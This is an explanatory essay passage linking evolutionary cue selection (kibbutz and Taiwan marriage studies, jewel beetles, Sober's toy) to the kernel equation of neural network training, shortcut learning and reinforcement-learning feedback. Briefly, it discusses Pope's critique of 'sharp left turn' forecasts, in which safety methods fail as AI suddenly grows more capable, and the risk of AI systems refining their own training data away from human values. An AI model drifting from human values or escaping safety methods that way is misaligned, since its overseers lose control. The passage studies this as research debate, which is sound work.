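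Shor and Simchai did new interviews rather than reanalyzing the marriages Shepher had studied. They interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with the same peers from birth to at least age six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one of these peers, and another 20% reported moderate attraction. About 43% were indifferent, and only two people described aversion. Yet only three of the 60 had had consensual intercourse with a member of their group. Half of the interviewees mentioned not wanting to harm the group as a reason they weren't attracted to these peers or didn't act on an attraction.

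These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion but compatible with a weaker effect. The participants had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and the study counted a person as attracted if they had been attracted to at least one of them. It also did not compare this with attraction to people outside the group. One man said he had been mildly attracted to the girls he grew up with, but somewhat less than to other girls.

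The sociologists Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell replied that many participants had grown up when kibbutz children were already sleeping at their parents' homes. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai answer that they had excluded such people. Everyone in the sample had slept, eaten and showered with peers until at least age six, the age by which Westermarck's supporters say the effect should be complete.

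*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) discusses another reply, from Rantala and Marcinkowska, who suggest that peers felt no aversion because they had never seen their own mothers care for the other children. But according to the 2007 study, 14 to 18 years of living together has about the same effect as the maternal cue, and many kibbutz peers lived together for that long. A defender could say that the real cue is shared parental care, not living together. That might be right, but shared parental care is another property that would nearly always have accompanied the others in the ancestral record.

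New data from the kibbutzim did not settle the matter. Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people in a 2012 study. Shor reports that men were less attracted to the women they had lived with longer, as Westermarck would predict, but women were more attracted to the men they had lived with longer. Participants also rated sex between different pairs from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), giving an average of 3.76 for a brother and sister and 8.86 for kibbutz classmates. Since kibbutz children spent more time with classmates than with siblings, Shor attributes the gap to the incest taboo. He also considers whether children detected traces of breastfeeding on their mothers when a sibling was born.

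Better evidence for some effect of growing up together comes from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied more than 14,000 Taiwanese marriages. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25% more children than couples raised together, who were 2.5 times as likely to divorce. The difference was larger when the girl was adopted younger. Parental disapproval can't explain the result, because the families insisted on these marriages. But critics note that the adopted girls were often treated harshly and that such marriages had low status. The effect on attraction is probably real, but it could have more than one cause. *Beyond Westermarck* argues that two other mechanisms, one based on sharing a mother figure and the other on comparing people with her, also fit the data from both Taiwan and the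 kibbutzim.

### Misled animals and the search for the cue

Biologists can learn more about which cues an adaptation uses by changing what a living animal encounters. In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how they then put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all. None left unless the researchers removed it, and one male elsewhere stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

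Female jewel beetles are large and golden brown, with small bumps on their backs. The bottles were also large and golden brown, with similar bumps near the base. In the beetles' past, anything with those properties was almost certainly a female. The males' response to the bottles shows that they react to one or more of these properties rather than to femaleness itself, but it doesn't show which ones. Later bottles were mostly darker and lacked the bumps, so if males ignored them, either change could be the reason. Some years afterward, park rangers saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment. This suggests that color or reflected light can be enough without the bumps, but nobody had varied the two separately.

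Ethologists, who study animal behavior, do this with models. Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill to get food. He showed them cardboard heads that differed in the color or position of the patch. If chicks peck more at one of two heads that differ only in patch color, then color affects pecking.

Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, tested how nine chicks of a related species responded to bills of different shapes. They pecked about 27 times a minute at either a normal or a pointed bill, but only 10 times at a rounded or short one. Shape therefore affected how often these chicks pecked on average, though one pecked slightly more often at the short bill than at the normal one.

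Such experiments can mislead if the animals have seen some models more often than others. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, point out that people cite Tinbergen's experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red, but in his original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch. Tinbergen's explanation was that he had used the red model as his standard and shown it much more often than the others, so the chicks had grown used to it.

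Experiments with models can also reveal responses that no record of the past would contain. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white stripes than at a realistic model of a gull's head. No ancestral chick had a parent that looked like the rod, so a list of every bill that chicks ever saw would not include it.

### Selection of and selection for

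Philosophers have asked a related question about selection itself. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober describes a toy, a clear tube with balls inside. Horizontal dividers split the tube into levels, and their holes get smaller toward the bottom. Each size of ball has its own color, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, only the small green balls reach the bottom.

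Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, which describes the result, but selection *for* small size, which is why those balls got through. A list of the balls at the bottom doesn't show whether size or color let them through. Painting a large ball green would show that color makes no difference, because the ball still wouldn't get through.

The same distinction applies to organs. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, so selection preserved both properties. But selection was only for pumping, because the noise didn't help anyone survive.

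### Can selection distinguish properties that always occur together?

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that the theory of natural selection can justify this distinction. If two properties always occurred together, they argue, then the same individuals had both, and the same individuals survived whichever property was selected for. Saying that selection was for one and not the other is a claim about what would have happened if the two had occurred separately, and selection can't respond to events that didn't happen.

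Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini see two ways to supply the missing fact. A mind could do it, as when a breeder chooses dogs for their coats and doesn't care what else comes with them. But natural selection has no mind. Laws of nature linking traits to fitness could also do it, but they think there are no such laws, because a trait's effect on fitness depends too much on circumstances. Being small may help an animal hide but also make it easier to kill. They conclude that the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

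The same year, Sober replied in *Philosophy of Science* that two perfectly correlated traits can still have different effects. His toy sorts balls by size because its holes are too small for large balls. This requires no mind and no consideration of what would happen to a large green ball. Biologists need to know what small size did in a particular population, and they don't need a general law that it is good for animals. They can investigate its effect by changing one trait or by looking at other populations where the traits don't always occur together.

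Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar answer in the *Boston Review*. They hold that selection is a causal process and that two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. On this view, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have found a problem for anyone who infers causes from correlations alone, but not for the theory of evolution.

This seems right about hearts. Physiologists can find out what hearts do, and the theory of natural selection then explains why the useful effect matters for evolution. A defender of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini could accept that pumping causes survival and still object that we can't learn this from the theory alone. That objection is weak, since astronomers can't learn Jupiter's mass from the theory of gravity alone either.

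### When the cues never separated

Cues are harder to identify than the function of a heart, because Sober's distinction can point to the wrong property. Incest was harmful because relatives share harmful gene variants, so there was selection for avoiding kin. But if Westermarck was right, the avoidance mechanism responds to living together, which does no genetic harm. Someone could know exactly why avoidance was beneficial and still be wrong about the cue.

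Suppose that some ancestors inherited a mechanism that used time together, that others inherited one that used the mother's care of a newborn, and that the two cues picked out the same people in every ancestral family. Carriers of both designs would then have avoided the same partners and left the same number of children. If neither design took more resources to build or run, selection could not have favored one over the other. Similarly, if half of the smallest balls in Sober's toy were green and half were blue, both colors would reach the bottom, and the sizes of the holes would not explain why a particular ball there was blue.

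Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right about this limited case, though it doesn't support their general conclusion. There was still selection for avoiding kin, and both designs did well because they achieved it. Chance, or the order in which mutations arose, decided which design the species ended up with. Living people also still use one particular cue, because their brains respond to it and not to the other. The replies by Sober and by Block and Kitcher show that such causal facts can exist despite a perfect correlation, but they don't provide a way to find those facts in a record of past environments and births.

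Perfect correlations are probably rare, and a complete record would be more useful where the cues sometimes disagreed. Suppose that one person in 500 grew up with someone about whom the two cues disagreed, and that following the worse cue reduced that person's number of children by 5%. A design that used the better cue would have an average advantage of 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than about $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the effective number of breeding individuals. If $N$ was 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%, so selection would have had some influence. If the cues had disagreed for only one person in 5,000, the advantage would have been 0.001%, and chance would have mattered more.

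A full record could therefore rule out cues that often led to harmful mistakes, if better designs had been available. Lieberman and colleagues used knowledge of foragers this way to choose two promising cues before collecting data. But the record could not distinguish between cues that had worked about equally well. It could be more useful if it included what ancestors did in the rare cases where the cues conflicted, because those cases would be natural experiments on the mechanism. If the cues had never conflicted, even a record of all behavior would not show which one the adaptation uses.

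Biologists would then have to examine the mechanism itself or separate the cues in the present. They can move newborn animals between litters, so that some grow up with unrelated animals and apart from their siblings. With humans, they have to rely on societies that happen to separate the cues, and those societies usually differ in other ways too. Kibbutz peers were unrelated, but they were also about the same age, and many of the women told Shor and Simchai that the boys in their group had seemed immature.

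## What would the equivalent composite be for a trained neural network?

The equation for a single training step of a neural network contains both parts of the composite, frequency and effect. It also contains a third quantity, which depends on the learner as well as the data.

### How training on one example changes the answer to another

Suppose a developer trains a model for one step and wants to know how much its output on some other input $x$ will change. For each weight, the developer can multiply the distance it moved by the rate at which the output on $x$ rises with that weight. Adding up the products gives

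$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i k(x, x_i)\,\ell'_i \qquad \text{where} \qquad k(x, x_i) = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output on $x$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the sum covers the examples $x_i$ in the batch. The loss derivative $\ell'_i$ is the rate at which the loss on example $i$ rises as the output on it rises. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is the output minus the right answer. It is negative when the output is too low, and the minus sign in front turns this into an upward push.

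The function $k$ is the kernel. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output on $x$ rises with each weight, and the kernel multiplies the gradients for $x$ and $x_i$ entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large if the outputs on both inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, zero if they depend on different weights, and negative if raising the output on one input lowers it on the other. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) derives the equation for any model whose output changes smoothly with its weights.

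The equation has much the same form as the sum in the root example. Documents that appear more often add to it more often, as more frequent droughts do in that example. The loss derivative corresponds to the effect on fitness, and it also depends on what the model would have done anyway. A document that the model already predicts perfectly therefore adds nothing, however often it appears. The kernel, which has no separate counterpart in Tooby and Cosmides's definition, determines which other inputs each example affects and how strongly.

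Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the equation to language models one token at a time. Their version of the loss derivative, which they call the token force, is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the correct token is one minus the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives an entry of 0.5, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. With equal kernels, about fifty tokens predicted at 0.99 would push as hard as one predicted at 0.5. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a push toward one token is also a push away from the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats this push away as a separate term.

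Rare, strong effects and common, weak ones can both matter here, as they did for the roots. Ren and colleagues describe two ways new training can damage an old behavior: collision, in which a few tokens push hard against it, and erosion, in which many tokens push weakly and the effects accumulate. Filtering out the tokens with the most extreme forces reduces collisions, while giving the new training answers a separate format works better against erosion.

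### Two learners with the same data

Two models trained on identical data can differ because of their kernels. Suppose each input consists of two numbers that always match each other and the label, so (+1, +1) is labeled +1 and (−1, −1) is labeled −1. These numbers are like two cues of kinship that always occurred together in ancestral families.

Two learners, A and B, use the same linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and both start with weights of zero. They differ only in their learning rates. Learner A uses a rate of 0.01 for $w_1$ and 0.09 for $w_2$, and learner B does the reverse.

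| Step | Loss (A and B) | A's weights | B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.010, 0.090 | 0.090, 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.019, 0.171 | 0.171, 0.019 |
| End | 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |

On the training data, the output depends only on the sum of the two weights. Learning stops when that sum reaches 1, by which point each weight has changed in proportion to its learning rate. Learners A and B then give the same outputs on all the training data, but when the two inputs conflict, as in (+1, −1), A gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and B gives +0.8.

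Their training logs would list the same examples in the same order and the same loss at every step. Only the code and the checkpoints would differ. In a model with two weights, anyone can read the answer from a checkpoint, but that doesn't work for a model with 1.61 billion.

Unequal rates are common in practice. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) includes this adjustment in the kernel, between the two gradients. The kernel for learner A is therefore $1 \cdot x_1 x'_1 + 9 \cdot x_2 x'_2$. It equals 1 − 9 = −8 between the training input (+1, +1) and the conflicting input (+1, −1), so each step that raises the output on the first lowers it on the second. For learner B, the kernel between these two inputs is +8.

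### Which features a network learns first

For a whole data set, researchers can combine the kernel with the data to find out which patterns a network learns first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, do this for very wide networks with the equation

$$\lambda\,\phi(x) = \int k(x, z)\,\phi(z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Here $\phi$ is a pattern, meaning a function that gives a number for every possible input, and $p(z)$ is the data density, or how common inputs like $z$ are in the training data. The right-hand side is the average, over the data, of the pattern's value at $z$ times the kernel between $z$ and $x$. This averaging changes the shape of most patterns. If it only changes a pattern's size, by a factor $\lambda$, the pattern is an eigenfunction and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

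The eigenvalues determine the speed of learning. In a very wide network with a squared-error loss, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the error along its eigenfunction falls to 1% of its initial value while the error along the other is still at 63%.

Since $k$ and $p$ appear as a product inside the integral, the data density alone doesn't determine the eigenfunctions. For example, learners A and B each have an eigenfunction that equals +1 and −1 on the two training inputs, with the same eigenvalue. But on the conflicting input (+1, −1), learner A's eigenfunction equals −0.8 and learner B's equals +0.8.

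Frequency still matters a great deal. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive the eigenvalues of a linear network whose data form clusters. If two clusters have perpendicular centers, each at distance 1 from zero, with a variance of 0.05 around each center, and one cluster has 95% of the data, their formula gives eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.10. Input size also matters, because the formula multiplies each cluster's share of the data by the squared distance of its center from zero. The two eigenvalues would be equal if the rare cluster's center were about 4.4 times as far from zero.

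Denser data can similarly offset the complexity of a pattern. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports that the time a very wide network with one-dimensional inputs takes to learn a wave is proportional to the square of the wave's frequency and inversely proportional to the local density of the data. At the same density, a wave with three times the frequency takes nine times as long to learn, but it takes no longer if the data around it is nine times as dense.

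Hermann and colleagues found that linear models mostly don't favor features that are easy to extract. This result need not contradict the example of learners A and B. In their experiments the two features sometimes disagreed, so one set of weights fitted the data best. Their proof for linear networks also covers a narrower case, where a feature is rescaled but the shape of the eigenfunctions is held fixed, whereas the learning rates in the example change that shape.

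Suppose instead that the two inputs conflict in 1% of the training examples, and that the label follows the first input in those cases. The best weights are then 1 and 0, and both learners will reach them if training goes on long enough. But learner A first moves quickly to about 0.1 and 0.9, and its remaining error then shrinks about 280 times more slowly than its error on the common examples did at first. If training stops soon after the loss levels off, learner A will still follow the wrong input, even though its training data contained evidence against doing so.

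### Where the equation is exact

Domingos's derivation is exact only for infinitely small steps and approximate for ordinary ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an error term per step that grows with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the error of each step to about a quarter, but the run then needs twice as many steps, so the total error falls by about half.

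*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the error by following the gradient on $x$ continuously from the old weights to the new ones, while keeping the training gradients fixed. The finished model is then exactly a sum with one kernel for each training step. For Open-1B, the sum would have 80,957 kernels, and researchers could compute them only by going through the whole run again.

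Predicting the run in advance requires a kernel that stays the same throughout, which is strictly the case only in infinitely wide networks. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, so the gradients hardly change and the eigenfunction equation is a reliable guide to the order of learning. In ordinary networks, the kernel changes during training because the network's internal features change, and Ren acknowledges that the fixed-kernel theory has trouble capturing this. However, in the fine-tuning of language models, the influence of one example on others stays roughly stable in relative terms, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025).

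Domingos concludes from his result that a deep network effectively stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. He therefore doubts that such networks discover new representations of the data. This doubt seems to go too far. In his theorem, the measure of similarity between two inputs, called the kernel, is an average over the whole path of training, which every example helped to determine. A network could discover a new representation, and the discovery would show up as a change in the kernel.

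A changing kernel also means that each example changes both the model's outputs directly and the kernel that later examples work through. For instance, early training on ordinary French might make French legal documents more effective later. The sum would credit the legal documents with everything that happened at their own steps, though much of it would not have happened without the earlier French text. So the sum accounts for the direct changes but doesn't show how the model would have turned out without a given document. Influence functions, an attribution method, try to estimate that.

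### The effective training distribution

The direct contributions of an example over the whole run can serve as its weight in a composite. Let $b$ be a number that measures some behavior of the model, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular question. Then the contribution of example $i$ and its share of the total are

$$C_i(b) = -\sum_t \eta_t\, n_{i,t}\, \ell'_{i,t}\, k_t(b, x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i(b) = \frac{|C_i(b)|}{\sum_j |C_j(b)|}$$

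Here $n_{i,t}$ is 1 if example $i$ was in the batch at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $k_t$ is the kernel at that step, and the batch size is part of $\eta_t$. The vertical bars drop the sign, as in the formula for droughts. The effective training distribution for a behavior is the training data reweighted in this way, by how much each part shaped that behavior.

A training log provides some of these quantities more directly than others. An ordered list of documents is enough to find $n_{i,t}$. The loss derivatives require the model's state at each step, because the average losses in a log don't separate one example from another. The kernel requires gradients for both the example and the behavior. A log with frequent checkpoints therefore has enough information to estimate all three, but the estimates still have to be calculated.

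The weights on training examples differ from one behavior to another, as the EEA differs from one adaptation to another. Domingos notes that in his theorem the coefficient on each training example depends on the input, unlike in a standard kernel machine. A rental contract in the corpus may carry weight for a question about deposits and almost none for a limerick. The grain problem also applies here, because "answers legal questions" could be one behavior or several thousand, each with its own weights.

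Weights on documents are also different from weights on regularities. For learners A and B, every training example has the same share $q_i$ in every behavior, since the examples differ only in sign. Their effective training distributions over documents are therefore identical, so even a perfect list of document weights would not show how the learners differ. To find the weights on regularities, we can change one input at a time in the finished model. Starting from (+1, +1), reversing the first input changes learner A's output by 0.2, and reversing the second changes it by 1.8. The second regularity therefore has 90% of the weight for learner A, compared with 10% for learner B.

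The signed contributions do better here. On the conflicting input, every training example pushed learner A's output down and learner B's output up. But a researcher would have to think of testing an input on which the two regularities conflict, and would find no hint of one in the training data.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro argue that training a language model is much closer to evolution than to learning. In their account, the text corpus is the environment and prediction error is the selection pressure. Variation comes first from the random starting weights and then from the training steps, which they compare to small mutations. The architecture is a kind of "digital genome" that limits which solutions training can find. Reinforcement learning from human ratings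 adds another filter, which they compare to sexual selection.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro mainly want to defend the idea that children have an innate capacity for grammar. Some researchers take the success of language models as evidence against this idea, because the models acquired grammar from text alone. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that if training resembles evolution, it provides little evidence about how a child acquires a language. They also point out that engineers had built biases into the models' architecture, so the models did not start from a blank slate.

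The strongest part of the comparison is that a population and a network both accumulate many small changes, each weighted by its consequences. The importance of the architecture also fits, since the architecture helps determine the kernel. Their argument from scale is weaker. They cite an estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, but this measures only the amount of exposure, and a very long course of learning could involve just as much.

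The comparison of training steps to mutations is the least convincing part. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, while gradient descent calculates which direction will reduce the loss. It also adjusts a single configuration to reduce its errors and does not select from a population, although Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro write that training gradually eliminates configurations that violate the rules of grammar.

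Even so, evolution has something like a kernel. A trait responds to selection faster when the population has more heritable variation in it. Suppose two cues are equally useful and selection favors attention to both equally. If attention to the second cue has nine times as much heritable variation, it will at first increase nine times as fast. Two populations with the same past could therefore come to rely on different cues, as learners A and B did. The 1990 definition leaves this variation out, or at most includes it indirectly by comparing a design with the alternatives then in the population.

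The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues against drawing any lessons about AI from evolution. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to forecasts that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, and that methods for keeping them safe will then fail. Pope objects that human genes changed only slightly in each generation, while each brain went through more than a billion updates, nearly all of which were lost when the person died. Progress became far faster once culture let people pass on what they had learned. Developers don't train AI in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

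He adds that each person learns from birth in modern conditions, so ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs" of a similar system, and people today are not products of an ancestral environment placed in a new one. Kibbutz children, for example, grew up in the shared nurseries, so the new conditions shaped their development instead of only testing a finished mechanism. The beetles on the bottles are closer to a trained model in new conditions, assuming males don't have to learn what a female looks like.

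Pope's argument is strong against forecasts that rest on the analogy, but it weakens the composite much less. The composite needs only a frequency, a consequence and a rule for how one experience affects other responses, and both evolution and learning within a lifetime have all three. Pope disagrees with van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro about which of these processes AI training resembles more, but the kernel equation holds either way.

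Before an environment can serve as training data, someone must also specify how to turn situations into losses or rewards. A developer could use the same million emails to train a model to predict the next word, detect spam, or guess the sender's age. The documents and their frequencies would be the same each time, but the loss derivatives would differ, so the three models would learn different things. In evolution, these consequences always come from reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides include them in the definition of the EEA, but people who call a corpus a model's environment leave them out.

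### When the model helps to produce its own data

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's description of a language model's environment as essentially static fits pretraining on a fixed corpus but not reinforcement learning, in which the model produces the attempts it learns from. In the simplest method, each attempt moves the weights in the direction that makes that attempt more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward minus the average reward. The reward therefore takes the place of the loss derivative. Because the frequency of each kind of attempt depends on the model, the learner contributes to the composite in two ways, through the kernel and through the attempts it produces.

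This can strengthen a preference the model happened to start with. Suppose two methods always solve a certain kind of problem, and everything else fails. At first the model uses method 1 in 9% of its attempts and method 2 in 1%, and it fails in the other 90%. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable score for each option, and training changes that score in proportion to how often the model tries the option, so the score for method 1 starts out rising nine times as fast. By the time the model succeeds in 99% of its attempts, it uses method 1 about 98.6% of the time, and its use of method 2 has fallen from 1% to 0.4% even though method 2 always works.

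A developer who looked only at the problems and the scoring rule would have no reason to expect one method over the other. A log of the attempts would show the shift, but only for this run. If the model had made just 100 attempts before its habits changed, there would have been a 37% chance that it never tried method 2. A run with a different random seed could have gone differently, much as the order of mutations can affect which of two equally good designs a species evolves.

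Animals also shape the conditions that select them, as in the contest between cheating and detecting it. But a model in reinforcement learning can change its own training data within a few steps. Pope thinks it is riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data than to help with other AI research, because the feedback could lead them away from human values. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations.

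That is roughly the kernel equation in words, and it is reassuring only if similarity under the model's kernel matches people's judgments of similarity. The inputs (+1, −1) and (+1, +1) are similar for learner B, so training on one raises its output on the other, while the same training lowers learner A's output.

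## When several regularities fit the training data, which one does a model use?

Learners A and B relied on different inputs because of their learning rates. Nobody sets a separate learning rate for texture or grammar, but ordinary networks still favor some regularities over others that fit the training data as well or better. Researchers call a regularity a shortcut if a network uses it instead of the one its designers intended and it works on the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network that identifies cows by the grass around them may miss a cow on a beach.

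In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, mostly classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Around the same time, other researchers found that networks often classified objects by their backgrounds. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that language models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another tended to label any sentence that reused the first one's words as following from it, such as "the doctor paid the actor" after "the doctor was paid by the actor". One weakness in the texture evidence is that people may have relied on shape partly because they couldn't identify the textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that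 people scored 0.73 at recognizing the shapes in such images but only 0.29 at recognizing the textures.

### Predictivity and availability

A network might rely more on texture because texture was the better guide in its training photographs, or because it could extract texture more easily. In 2023 Hermann and colleagues separated these two explanations. They use "predictivity" for how reliable a feature is in the training data, and "availability" for how easily a learner can extract and use it. A developer with a full log can find any feature's predictivity by counting, but availability also depends on the network.

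They set both in their synthetic data. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut, which both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature matches the class in 90% of examples, so its predictivity is 0.9. The shortcut's predictivity is the same or lower. A fixed formula then multiplies each feature by an amplification factor, spreads it across 100 positions in a random pattern, and adds the two results to produce an input of 100 numbers. Doubling a feature's factor makes it twice as large in the input without making it more predictive. The shortcut's factor was up to 64 times the core feature's.

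Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples. They then gave it 900 new inputs that covered the combinations of the two features evenly, including many in which the features conflicted. If the network's answers match each feature at least half of the time, their measure of reliance on the shortcut comes to

$$\text{reliance} = 2\,(a_s - a_c)$$

Here $a_s$ is the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut, and $a_c$ is the share that match the sign of the core feature. A network that used only the shortcut would score +1, and one that used only the core feature would score −1. Even the best possible classifier usually relies partly on the shortcut, because the shortcut contains information that the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the best classifier's reliance from the network's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

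When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, the bias also appeared when the shortcut was less predictive, and Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. The bias measures how much more a network uses the shortcut than the shortcut's predictivity justifies, so a positive bias doesn't always mean that the network relies mainly on the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, the value in one of their illustrated examples, would then have a reliance of −0.14 and still use the core feature slightly more.

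The bias also depended on the architecture, and it grew as they added layers while holding the data fixed at an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Another kind of availability also mattered, which was how easily the network could recover a feature from the input. In another experiment, they amplified both features equally but scrambled the core feature by passing it through several random nonlinear layers. The networks then preferred the shortcut, which was easier to recover.

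They also derive an approximate rule for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ is the distance of its average from zero in each class. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to distances of 1.28 and 1.04, so by this rule the output becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little idea of its size.

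The same thing happened with images. In one experiment, the colors of a circle and a square carried the two features, and a standard image network favored the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. In another, the network classified birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a data set called Waterbirds. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As Hermann and colleagues made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would have for the best classifier. They restored some of the accuracy by enlarging the bird, or by graying the background or removing patches of it. None of these changes affected how often the background matched the bird, so a table of correlations from the training log would have stayed the same.

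### Why the preference can outlast training

Availability affects how fast a network learns a feature, as the kernel equation implies, and a better feature that is learned more slowly sometimes catches up. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on colored digits quickly learned the color, which was a shortcut, and that the digit became dominant later. But noise in the data could keep the shortcut dominant.

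Lim and colleagues show why noise matters. They analyze a linear network trained with a squared-error loss on data that form clusters, where the large clusters contain the examples that fit the shortcut. If the cluster centers are perpendicular, the network's final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its center from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. In the earlier example, the two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, and each has its center at distance 1 and a variance of 0.05. The network learns the common cluster ten times as fast as the rare one. After training, the weights are 0.95 for the common cluster and 0.50 for the rare one, though the right value for both centers is 1.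 With no variance, both weights would be 1.

A weight on the rare cluster's direction helps with only 5% of the examples, but it responds to the scatter in all the others and adds noise to their outputs, so a smaller weight gives a lower average loss. More training can't remove this effect because the formula describes the network with the lowest possible loss. The effect also doesn't depend on the assumption of a fixed kernel.

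Most classifiers use a logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow and so pushes a network toward the largest possible margin between the classes. An earlier explanation was that this push makes networks favor the shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network with a very strong penalty on large outputs reaches the same decision boundary as one trained on squared error. That boundary also favors the shortcut, so the push toward large margins can't be the only cause.

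They also trained nonlinear networks on five sets of images. In four sets, they made a cue such as ink color or background match the label in 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. In the fifth, a set of celebrity faces, they kept the natural correlations. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognized 83% of the blonde women as blonde but only 40% of the blonde men. The table shows the accuracy of similar networks on test photographs of birds, cats and dogs.

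| Animal | Usual cue in training | Accuracy with the usual cue | Accuracy with the opposite cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water background | 93% | 47% |
| Landbird | Land background | 99% | 76% |
| Cat | Dark fur | 91% | 23% |
| Dog | Bright fur | 94% | 94% |

Fur color matched the species for 95% of the cats and 95% of the dogs, but it greatly affected how the network classified cats and had no effect on how it classified dogs. The network had apparently learned to answer "cat" for animals that were both catlike and dark, and "dog" for everything else. This rule differs from both the intended regularity and the simple color rule that a developer would notice in the data.

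Lim and colleagues conclude that shortcuts dominated the networks' outputs, which seems too strong for the bird results. A rule that counted only waterbirds on water as waterbirds matched about 83% of the network's answers, but the correct labels matched 82%. The differences between rows and columns in the table are better evidence because they show directly how much the background changed the answers.

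### Tests with part of the input missing

For text, researchers often look for cues by removing part of each example. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus has about 550,000 training pairs, each with a description of a scene (the premise) and a second sentence (the hypothesis). A model must decide whether the hypothesis is true, false or uncertain given the premise. In principle, nobody can do this from the hypothesis alone.

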